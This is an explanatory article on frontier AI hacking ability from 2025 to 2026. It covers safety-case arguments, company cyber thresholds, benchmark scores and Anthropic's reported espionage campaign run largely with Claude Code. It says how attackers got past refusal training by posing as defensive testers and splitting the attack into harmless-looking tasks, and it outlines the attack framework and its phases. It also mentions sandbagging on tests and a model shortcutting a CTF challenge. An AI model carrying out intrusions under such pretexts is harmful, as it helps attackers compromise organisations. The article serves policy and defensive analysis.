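# AI hacking ability and its misuse, 2025–2026: from claims that models could not do serious harm to observed attacks

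## What does it mean to call an AI model safe because it cannot do harm?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. With access to tools such as a command line, they can also run that code, look at the result and try again. Developers call models that work this way agents. Software engineers and hackers both need these skills, so the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, test how well a new model can attack computer systems.

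Hacking often relies on vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that weaken security. Code that uses a vulnerability is called an exploit. A program's maintainers can publish a fix once they learn of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability they do not know about, so no fix exists when somebody finds or uses it.

A company that releases a model with some of these skills needs a reason to think the release is safe. Until late 2025, developers often said that the model was not good enough at hacking to cause serious harm. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. "Severe" meant thousands of people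 dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a model could be of real use to criminals and still fall below the threshold. OpenAI also expected that its models would soon be capable enough that this reason no longer held.

### Unable, contained or trustworthy

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and some other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers do the same. Unlike a checklist of good practices, a safety case requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable, and the system is presumed unsafe until that argument is convincing.

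*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument is that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument is that it cannot do it with its safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do it but will consistently behave well anyway. Suppose a criminal asks a model to break into a hospital's network. A model that is safe through inability tries and fails. A controlled model has the skill, but a filter blocks the request, or the company running the model notices and closes the account. A trustworthy model declines, even though it has the skill and no safeguard stops it.

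Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood argument that a model is safe, and they observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, whether or not they said so. A developer who wants to show that safeguards hold has to consider every way around them, and attackers keep inventing more. Showing that a model is trustworthy requires knowing how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. To show inability, a developer only has to test the model's skill. The argument also covers more cases, because if a model really cannot hack, it hardly matters who uses it or whether a thief has removed its safeguards.

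This argument works only until models become capable of serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected that systems with much more dangerous capabilities would need one of the other two arguments, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

### From a broad claim to a test score

The template by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out a detailed inability argument for hacking. It was meant to spell out the reasoning that developers already used implicitly when they cited test results.

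The developer starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly and breaks it down until test results can support the pieces. It can split a claim into parts, or replace a claim about the real world with one about something similar that is easier to measure. Each step depends on an assumption, such as that the parts cover the whole or that the substitute resembles the original, and the developer writes the assumption down beside the step. The template also has a place for "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim.

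The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use techniques defenders already see and understand, and one about novel attacks that AI might one day make possible.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of harm and a target. The attackers come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation. The types of harm include malware, personalised phishing, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Targets range from poorly defended systems to the hardened systems of a power or water company. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the developer tests at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities.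 The developer reasons that a model that cannot enable even these attacks probably cannot enable anything worse.

In the template's main example, which uses one risk model, the developer claims that the AI system cannot uplift a "technical non-expert" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. The template also has a stricter definition, which counts help as uplift only if it raises the attacker to the level of a higher tier. The technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, who is comfortable with computers but knows little or nothing about security, and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience and a similar budget. Under the stricter definition, the developer is therefore claiming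 that the analyst, even with the model's help, performs worse than the apprentice.

The developer cannot test this on a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks. For hacking, these are usually capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are practice puzzles with a hidden string, the flag, that proves the solver got in. They are easy to grade because the solver either has the flag or does not. The template calls for one set of challenges on finding vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them. The first set ranges from locating a known flaw given a short description to finding complex new flaws that existing tools would miss.

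A score is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Ideally, the developer has human analysts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help them, and uses their results to decide which scores count as apprentice-level skill.

Researchers then evaluate the model in more than one setting. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks by conversing with the model, and researchers compare them with people who do not have it. In an automated evaluation, the model works through the tasks as an agent, alone or with occasional hints from a person. Both matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model. If the scores stay below the apprentice line in every setting, and reviewers find no material errors in how the tests ran, researchers can conclude that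 the model cannot raise the analyst to apprentice level, that it therefore cannot enable the easiest serious attacks, and that the risk from conventional attacks is therefore acceptable.

Nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on what the developer does after release. The developer must monitor how people use the model and what attackers are doing generally. It must also have a procedure for revising the safety case when the threat changes and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this argument could fail: harm could arrive faster than monitoring can detect it, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. Withdrawal does not work for an open model, because anyone can copy and keep the model.

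The safety case must be revised if events contradict it. If an attacker used ordinary techniques in a real network, and the AI did work that testers had concluded it could not do, that would be direct evidence against the case.

### Where the inference can break

Go back to the analyst and the apprentice, and suppose that the model has scored below the line. The conclusion could still be wrong.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges may not represent real intrusions, and the differences can raise or lower a model's score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out two differences in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A CTF gives the model an explicit objective, while a real attacker faces an ambiguous situation, and the model may have seen published solutions during training. Both tend to make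 a model look more capable than it is, so a poor score despite them is stronger evidence that the model cannot carry out real attacks.

The more worrying errors are those that understate a model's ability. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to be bad at. Skills that look weak when tested one at a time may also add up to more in combination, which a total score on separate puzzles will not reveal. Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must link several steps to reach a set goal, partly address this. They are closer to real operations, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may contain no defenders, which again makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in a real attack.

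The human comparison is also unreliable, because volunteers in a study do not have a criminal's motives. When a participant gives up after an afternoon, researchers learn little about what a determined person could get out of the same model in several weeks. Goemans and colleagues accept that an inability case loses credibility without reliable data on human uplift, and say that such experiments are expensive and hard to do well.

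A model can also score low because of weak elicitation, which means the evaluators failed to draw out its best performance. Better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) can all raise the score, sometimes dramatically. For risk models with sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving all of these until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, outsiders may know tricks that they keep to themselves, and a state may hold a private collection of vulnerabilities to train a model on. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main protection against missed ability is to set the threshold conservatively, so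 that a model that does somewhat better in real use than in testing still does nothing dangerous.

A safety case can also go out of date, because the developer tests the model once or a few times, but people keep building better tools for it after release. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that leaves room for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting and for a substantial amount of extra training. When real progress uses up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. This is sensible, but the developer has to set the buffer's size by forecasting progress in a fast-moving field.

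The weakest step may be choosing the easiest risk model. A model that cannot raise an analyst to the apprentice tier might still save an expert weeks of work, or let a competent gang attack a hundred companies instead of ten. A scheme based on skill tiers does not measure this help, because nobody moves up a tier. Goemans and colleagues recognized this gap and called for further research on AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent, and on AI systems that attack autonomously, which they considered speculative at the time.

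### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in conventional safety assurance, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly justify a single decision to release a finished model. The paper compares this with aerospace, where testing is one part of the case for an aircraft, but the larger part consists of engineering decisions made during development to reduce the chance of harm. A frontier model, they argue, is called safe because its developer could not find a problem with it.

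They also object that the template goes directly from its evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. This objection seems right, because monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency plan are evidence that the developer would respond to a novel attack, not that there is no risk of one.

The broader objection is only partly fair to Goemans and colleagues, who acknowledge that they address deployment decisions and that earlier decisions also matter. But it applies more strongly to arguments from inability than to other safety arguments. Engineers deliberately build safety margins into aircraft, whereas an AI model is bad at hacking because it is not yet good enough at programming and planning. The developer's ordinary work includes trying hard to improve both skills, which tends to remove the inability that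 the argument relies on.

Feakins and colleagues still think evaluations could form an important part of a fuller safety case, in which the developer identifies hazards early, records what it did about each one and states what risk remains. They fear "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. It is hard to show that a fuller case would work better. Buhl and colleagues had found little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in any industry, although most practitioners believe they are.

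### The thresholds that companies set

Companies make the inability argument mostly in their safety frameworks, the general policies they apply to all their frontier models. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards, and the developer can release a model below the thresholds without those safeguards. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind deems a model that reaches none of the framework's levels acceptable to develop and deploy because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company asks for a formal safety case only once a model reaches a critical level, so it never has to defend the inability argument in one.

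OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, called High and Critical. A model is High if it removes obstacles that now keep attackers from hacking on a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks. The worry at this level is that familiar attacks will become so easy to carry out in large numbers that they upset the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and it must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving to use it at large scale inside the company.

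A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it meets either of two conditions. It can, with no help from people, write working zero-day exploits of every degree of severity for many of the hardened critical systems in actual use. Or it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when given "only a high level desired goal". The concern at this level is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

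These definitions leave a good deal to judgement, such as what counts as "reasonably hardened". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) describes High more plainly, as covering models that can write working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial plants. Both examples in the April text concern automation, while the December text also covers helping a human intruder, which a model might do well before it could run an attack alone.

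Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The Critical wording still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restated both conditions and named the first model to meet the threshold.

Google DeepMind has one critical capability level for cyber, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by offering "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and the company measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. The definition names no type of attacker and no technique, so whether a model reaches the level depends almost entirely on how Google DeepMind estimates expected harm. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.

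It is less clear whether Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has set a formal threshold for hacking ability, meaning one that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum's table of its members' thresholds, compiled as of January 2026, has an entry for Anthropic under "Cyber Operations". It describes the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. The entry shows that Anthropic had described a dangerous level of hacking ability, but the table leaves out what each company must do when a model reaches its threshold. It therefore does not establish that any version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since 2025 required stronger safeguards at that level.

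The companies in the remaining entries assess the same problem in different ways. Amazon asks whether a model would help a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta looks at outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Microsoft grades models on a four-level scale from low to critical.

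The Forum reads almost all of the thresholds as being about how much a model helps human attackers, mostly those with little skill. Frameworks generally set no threshold for how much a model might help a highly skilled and well-funded group, such as a state's hacking unit, although the Forum acknowledges that these attackers could do the most damage. Microsoft's critical level is an exception because it also covers a model that enables well-resourced experts to carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets.

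## What did developers say about their models' hacking ability up to December 2025?

Developers' claims that a particular model could not do serious harm by hacking appear in the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards published at its release, rather than in the company's framework. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking in 2025. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold at any AI Safety Level (ASL), the policy's tiers of risk and safeguards, and that cyber needed "ongoing assessment". OpenAI judged each model against its High threshold, while Anthropic gave an overall opinion, to which its policy attached no safeguards.

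### Early warnings in the spring

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was mainly worried that a model might help unskilled attackers carry out many more attacks, or more destructive ones. It wrote that it was uncertain whether this risk was large enough to count as catastrophic, and it did not flatly claim that the model was incapable of serious harm.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges that it had developed with outside experts. An easy challenge would take a person less than three hours, and a medium one three to five. The model solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for its predecessor. Because it did poorly on the medium challenges, Anthropic did not run the hard ones.

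Anthropic tested the model on attacks across several machines. The model solved none of four such challenges by itself. Anthropic then tested it on three cyber ranges with Incalmo, software developed with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University that handles the low-level details of an attack. With Incalmo, the model stole all the target data in two of the three. Anthropic did not consider this a sign of immediate harm, since Incalmo did not yet work outside those scenarios, but called it a "foreshadowing" of the part such models might soon play.

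A month later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described "early warning" signs of rapid progress. In one year, Claude had gone from a high-school student's level on CTF challenges to an undergraduate's. Anthropic still judged that current models fell short of the threshold at which they would substantially raise risks to national security. It also said plainly that its models could not succeed on the large cyber ranges without special tools.

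### The Claude models that attackers could use in September

Anthropic's statements about the models available in September 2025 matter most, because in mid-September it detected what turned out to be an espionage campaign carried out largely with Claude. It disclosed the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic's newest model in September was Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Opus 4 and the cheaper Sonnet 4 had come out in May.

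Anthropic concluded that the two May models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It considered two levels of danger. At the lower level, ASL-3, a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or multiply the work of elite ones. At the higher level, ASL-4, a model could let a state with few resources operate like the best state hacking groups.

Anthropic gave separate results for five categories of CTF challenge. Across these, Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones, with up to 30 attempts at each. Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard. Each model solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of 40 taken from four hacking competitions. For the first time, a Claude model also completed a challenge involving several networked machines without assistance.

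These scores support Anthropic's claim, but the claim was narrow. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 challenges on attacking web applications, including all 11 easy ones. Anthropic ran those challenges because, in web attacks, a model "could provide meaningful uplift even with moderate success rates". By that standard, the card contained evidence that Opus 4 might already be useful to ordinary criminals.

Anthropic's tone became more urgent in July. Its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with the security firm Pattern Labs, described models as "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios". Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach after a failure and at carrying out multi-step attacks, but it still had trouble sticking to a long plan when it met an unexpected obstacle.

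Anthropic gave less evidence about Opus 4.1's hacking ability. It ran only some of its cyber tests because, it said, it had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. It used only automated tests, with no human uplift trials or new testing by government partners, because it considered the model an incremental improvement. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Anthropic also focused on confirming that the model was well below ASL-4, which did little to rule out the lower level of danger.

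Anthropic did not say in these conclusions that the models could not hack. A reader in September would have learned that the company thought a catastrophe unlikely, but little about whether Claude could help someone break into an ordinary company.

### GPT-5 and the value of a failed test

OpenAI also released GPT-5 in August and wrote that the GPT-5 models did not meet the threshold for High. This too was a claim about a threshold, though some of the evidence came close to showing that the models were simply unable to carry out attacks. OpenAI gave each model 30 attempts at each of five cyber range scenarios. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, completed none of them without hints. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, completed one of the simpler scenarios twice. On more than 100 public CTF challenges, both did about as well as earlier OpenAI models.

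Pattern Labs, an outside firm, ran its own tests of gpt-5-thinking. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that the model would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker.

Surprisingly, the smaller model did better on the cyber range. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model, gpt-5-thinking, typically made shorter attempts. If so, its failures were partly due to how long it kept going, which a later model or a different set-up could change. OpenAI also cautioned that its scores were probably lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them. Lower bounds can't support a strong claim that a model is incapable of something, because that requires an upper bound.

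### "Unable" in September, an "inflection point" in October

On 29 September 2025, in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic made the year's most categorical claim about what models could not do. It wrote that "current AI models", including this one, did not yet have the capabilities needed to substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events. It added that feedback from red teamers, specialists who tested the model for dangerous abilities, suggested it was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Anthropic had detected the suspicious activity behind the espionage case about two weeks earlier, and its claim about current models also covered the older Claude models available to the attackers.

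Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 private challenges built with the security firm Irregular, and the model scored close to zero on those rated expert-level. Neither Sonnet 4.5 nor any earlier Claude model captured any critical assets in five of the simulated networks that Anthropic used as cyber ranges. Anthropic considered this a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run an attack from start to finish, and judged that the gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophe.

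Other results from the same tests were less reassuring. In February Claude had needed Incalmo to make any progress on these ranges. By September Anthropic no longer supplied it, and Sonnet 4.5, working from an ordinary command line, succeeded in a 30-machine network where every previous model had failed. Anthropic also wrote that longer working limits, better scaffolding and repeated attempts might already add up to a "sizable overhang", meaning ability that existing evaluations did not fully capture. The company had therefore based its strongest statement about what the model could not do on failures in tests that, by its own account, might understate the model's ability.

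Four days later, Anthropic said in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point" and that models were now useful for security work in practice as well as in theory. It cited a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which teams used language models to search millions of lines of code and found real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. It also cited its own models' scores and the criminals and spies it had caught using Claude.

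The two statements are compatible, because a tool can be very useful to hackers without making a catastrophe more likely. But someone deciding how worried to be about Claude would have formed very different impressions from the system card and the announcement.

When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November, it summed up the evidence for the inflection point as "cyber capabilities doubling in six months". This claim was based on one benchmark, Cybench, in which Anthropic gave its models ten attempts at each of 37 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, solved 35.9% of them, and Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months later, solved 76.5%. A rate of 76.5% cannot double again, and the increase does not mean that Claude could break into twice as many companies or into networks twice as well defended.

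The trend also appeared on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real open-source software, in which a model receives a description of a known vulnerability and has to reproduce it. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities when Anthropic limited spending to $2 on each, the best result anyone had reported under that limit. With 30 attempts per vulnerability, at a total cost of about $45 for each vulnerability, it reproduced 66.7%. Anthropic pointed out that real attackers rarely face a $2 limit.

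Some of this progress was deliberate. Anthropic had assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, to help defenders, and had avoided work that clearly favored attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware. But attackers also have to find vulnerabilities, so Anthropic was training the model in one of the skills hacking requires while arguing that it was not good enough at hacking to be very dangerous.

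### OpenAI warns that High is coming

On 18 November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described a new programming model as "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but still below the High threshold. It was the most capable model at hacking that OpenAI had deployed, and the company expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

According to the card, OpenAI made this decision after studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and finding that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It paired these skills with three evaluations: CTF challenges, a cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI called excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a model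 to count as High.

OpenAI justified the rule by saying, correctly, that all three evaluations are easier than real operations. But the rule made it very hard to refute the claim that a model lacked High capability, because a model could do very well on every test the company had and still be rated below High. From then on, the conclusion depended on the company's judgement about what its tests left out, which outsiders could not check against a score.

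On 10 December OpenAI warned that its models' performance on CTF challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected the trend to continue, and said it would now plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". It also expected that people might be able to misuse any company's frontier model for hacking.

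Most of the post was about safeguards. OpenAI was training its models to refuse requests for clear cyber abuse while still helping with defensive work and education. It would also monitor its products for malicious activity, and could then block an answer, pass the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement, which combined automated and human review. It had hired outside experts to try to defeat all these protections together, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would. OpenAI conceded that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely harming defensive uses, because attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge.

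OpenAI also wanted to give defenders a head start. It planned to introduce a "trusted access" program soon to let people doing qualifying defensive work use more capable versions of its models. Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, was in private testing, and OpenAI planned to offer it free to some non-commercial open-source projects. A new Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners would advise the company on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse.

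OpenAI was preparing to move from the inability argument described earlier to the control argument. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that the company gave no date. After a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, however, OpenAI released a model that it rated High in that domain the following month.

After the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December but did not treat it as High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) credited the model with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". VentureBeat reported that it scored 87% on CVE-Bench and was OpenAI's best model yet on CTF challenges. The first model that OpenAI treated as High at launch was GPT-5.3-Codex, in 2026.

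### What a CTF score shows about real attacks

The rise from 27% to 76% is good evidence that OpenAI's models became much better at the technical core of hacking in three months. For its college-level and professional challenges, OpenAI required solutions that chain at least two exploitation steps and can't be copied from a textbook. A model that captures the flag has normally found a flaw and exploited it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet once found a flag by searching the computer's files, without using the intended vulnerability, and Anthropic reviewed some transcripts to catch such cases.

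Developers usually count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a fixed number of attempts, so allowing more attempts raises the score. The limit was 12 attempts for GPT-5, 30 for Opus 4 and 10 for the doubling Anthropic reported. Because the developers also used different challenges, OpenAI's 76% and Anthropic's 76.5% do not show that the two models were equally good.

Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the attack. Someone looking for a vulnerability in a program can download a copy and fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, but in a live network each failure may set off an alarm. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the models' ability to work for extended periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible, had prompted the December warning. Matin said such attacks are easier to defend against, and that "in any defended environment this would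 be caught pretty easily".

Matin is probably right about crude, persistent attacks on well-monitored networks, but the remark is weak reassurance about the models in general. OpenAI had acknowledged three weeks earlier that its cyber range lacked such defenses, so tests there could not measure how often defenders would catch a model. Pattern Labs had tested GPT-5 on challenges in avoiding detection, and the model succeeded 51% of the time on average, according to results OpenAI published in August. The remark also makes safety depend on the victim's defenses rather than the model's limits, and many hospitals, schools and small firms lack a defended environment in Matin's sense.

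CTF challenges also follow paths that their designers set in advance, and they leave out some of the work in real intrusions. As OpenAI pointed out, they do not measure whether a model can run a whole campaign, deceive people with false identities, adapt when defenders respond or navigate messy real data. OpenAI's other two tests covered only part of what was missing. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range had fewer distractions than a network in real use, which made the best route easier to find.

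These limits are serious for a model acting alone, and a high CTF score does not establish that it could carry out an attack from start to finish. They matter much less when a human attacker can supply what the model lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not complete a multi-machine challenge by itself in February, but it took all the data from two simulated networks once researchers had written software to organize the work. An attacker who writes similar software for real targets needs the model mainly for the individual technical steps, which are what CTF challenges measure best.

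## What happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025?

By the summer of 2025, at least one criminal was using Claude for most of the technical steps of real intrusions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes an extortionist whom the company labels GTG-2002. This person used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The extortionist stole files and threatened to publish them, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt them. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords, copied and sorted the data, studied the victims' finances to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom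 notes.

Security researchers call this "vibe hacking". When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November, it described the extortion case as a milder forerunner in which people were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". But in August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had reported that the criminal let Claude make "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (reprinted by OODA Loop).

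The two descriptions are partly compatible, because the extortionist wrote Claude a file of standing instructions, gave it access to some networks and worked alongside it during the intrusions. But the change from August to November was probably smaller than Anthropic later made it sound. The clearer differences are that the second attacker was a state-sponsored group, attacked many targets at once, and had written software to run Claude with little supervision.

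### Detection

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged suspicious activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's staff investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organizations in several countries. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

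Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It gave no exact number and named no victims, though it wrote that the group had gained access to major technology corporations and government agencies. It also did not say which version of Claude the group used.

Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath on 17 December that most of the break-in attempts failed and that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). So the group may have worked undisturbed for nearly two weeks, and some of its accounts probably stayed open for part of the ten days after that.

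Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The attackers got around the training by claiming to be security professionals doing defensive tests, and by splitting the attack across many accounts into small tasks that each looked harmless. In safety-case terms, the model's good behavior failed as a safeguard, and so did the company's monitoring for a while. The inability argument doesn't depend on either safeguard, but on how much Claude could do once it had accepted the tasks.

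### Who did what

People first had to build the framework, the software that ran the campaign. It broke each attack into tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. It also connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

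Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organizations and misled the model about the purpose |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed what it found |
| 3. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
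| 4. Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorized access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that a person made critical decisions at perhaps four to six points in each hacking campaign. These interventions were often brief. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) quoted Klein's examples of what the operators typed: "Yes, continue," "Don't continue," and "Are you sure about that?"

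It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether Claude would have failed without these approvals or whether the operators simply preferred to keep control. Graham listed the approvals among the campaign's "critical limitations", since the attack needed a human operator to progress. But the attackers designed the framework, and a spy agency may want a person to decide when to attack a foreign government, because a clumsy exploit can alert the victim and expose the operation. Giving an approval such as "Yes, continue" took little hacking skill, though some of the checking was necessary because Claude's reports were unreliable.

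### Did AI do 80 to 90% of the work?

The best-known number from the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of it. This number matters because Anthropic had reported, in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, its testers' view that the model could not run "mostly-autonomous" operations. Whether the campaign contradicts that judgement depends largely on what "mostly" refers to.

Anthropic has described AI's share of the work in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that AI executed 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the shorter post, it wrote that AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and that in the rest people reviewed its output and directed it. Shares of tactical work, total effort and number of tasks are different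 measures, and Anthropic published no data that would let others calculate any of them.

Anthropic published two examples that show how long Claude and a person each worked. In the first, Claude finds a vulnerability, writes an exploit, gains access and explores the system. Claude works for 1 to 4 hours and the person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the second, Claude searches a database and extracts what is valuable. Claude works for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time is the human minutes divided by the total human and AI minutes.

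| | Smallest human share | Largest human share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 2 ÷ (2 + 240) = 0.8% | 10 ÷ (10 + 60) = 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 5 ÷ (5 + 360) = 1.4% | 20 ÷ (20 + 120) = 14.3% |

The human share is therefore about 1 to 14%. Both ends of that range are unlikely, since they pair the quickest review with the longest AI run, or the slowest review with the shortest. If longer runs produced more for the operator to read, the human share was about 3 to 5%, and AI accounted for about 95 to 97% of the working time in these examples. That is more than Anthropic claimed for the campaign as a whole, so the company must have counted something other than time, or included human work that the examples leave out.

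Counting tasks instead gives a different answer. In the first example, Claude has five numbered tasks and the operator takes two actions, reviewing the findings and then approving the exploit, so the human share is 2 of 7, or 29%. But Anthropic breaks Claude's five tasks into 14 smaller steps, and counting those steps lowers the human share to 2 of 16, or 12.5%, for the same work.

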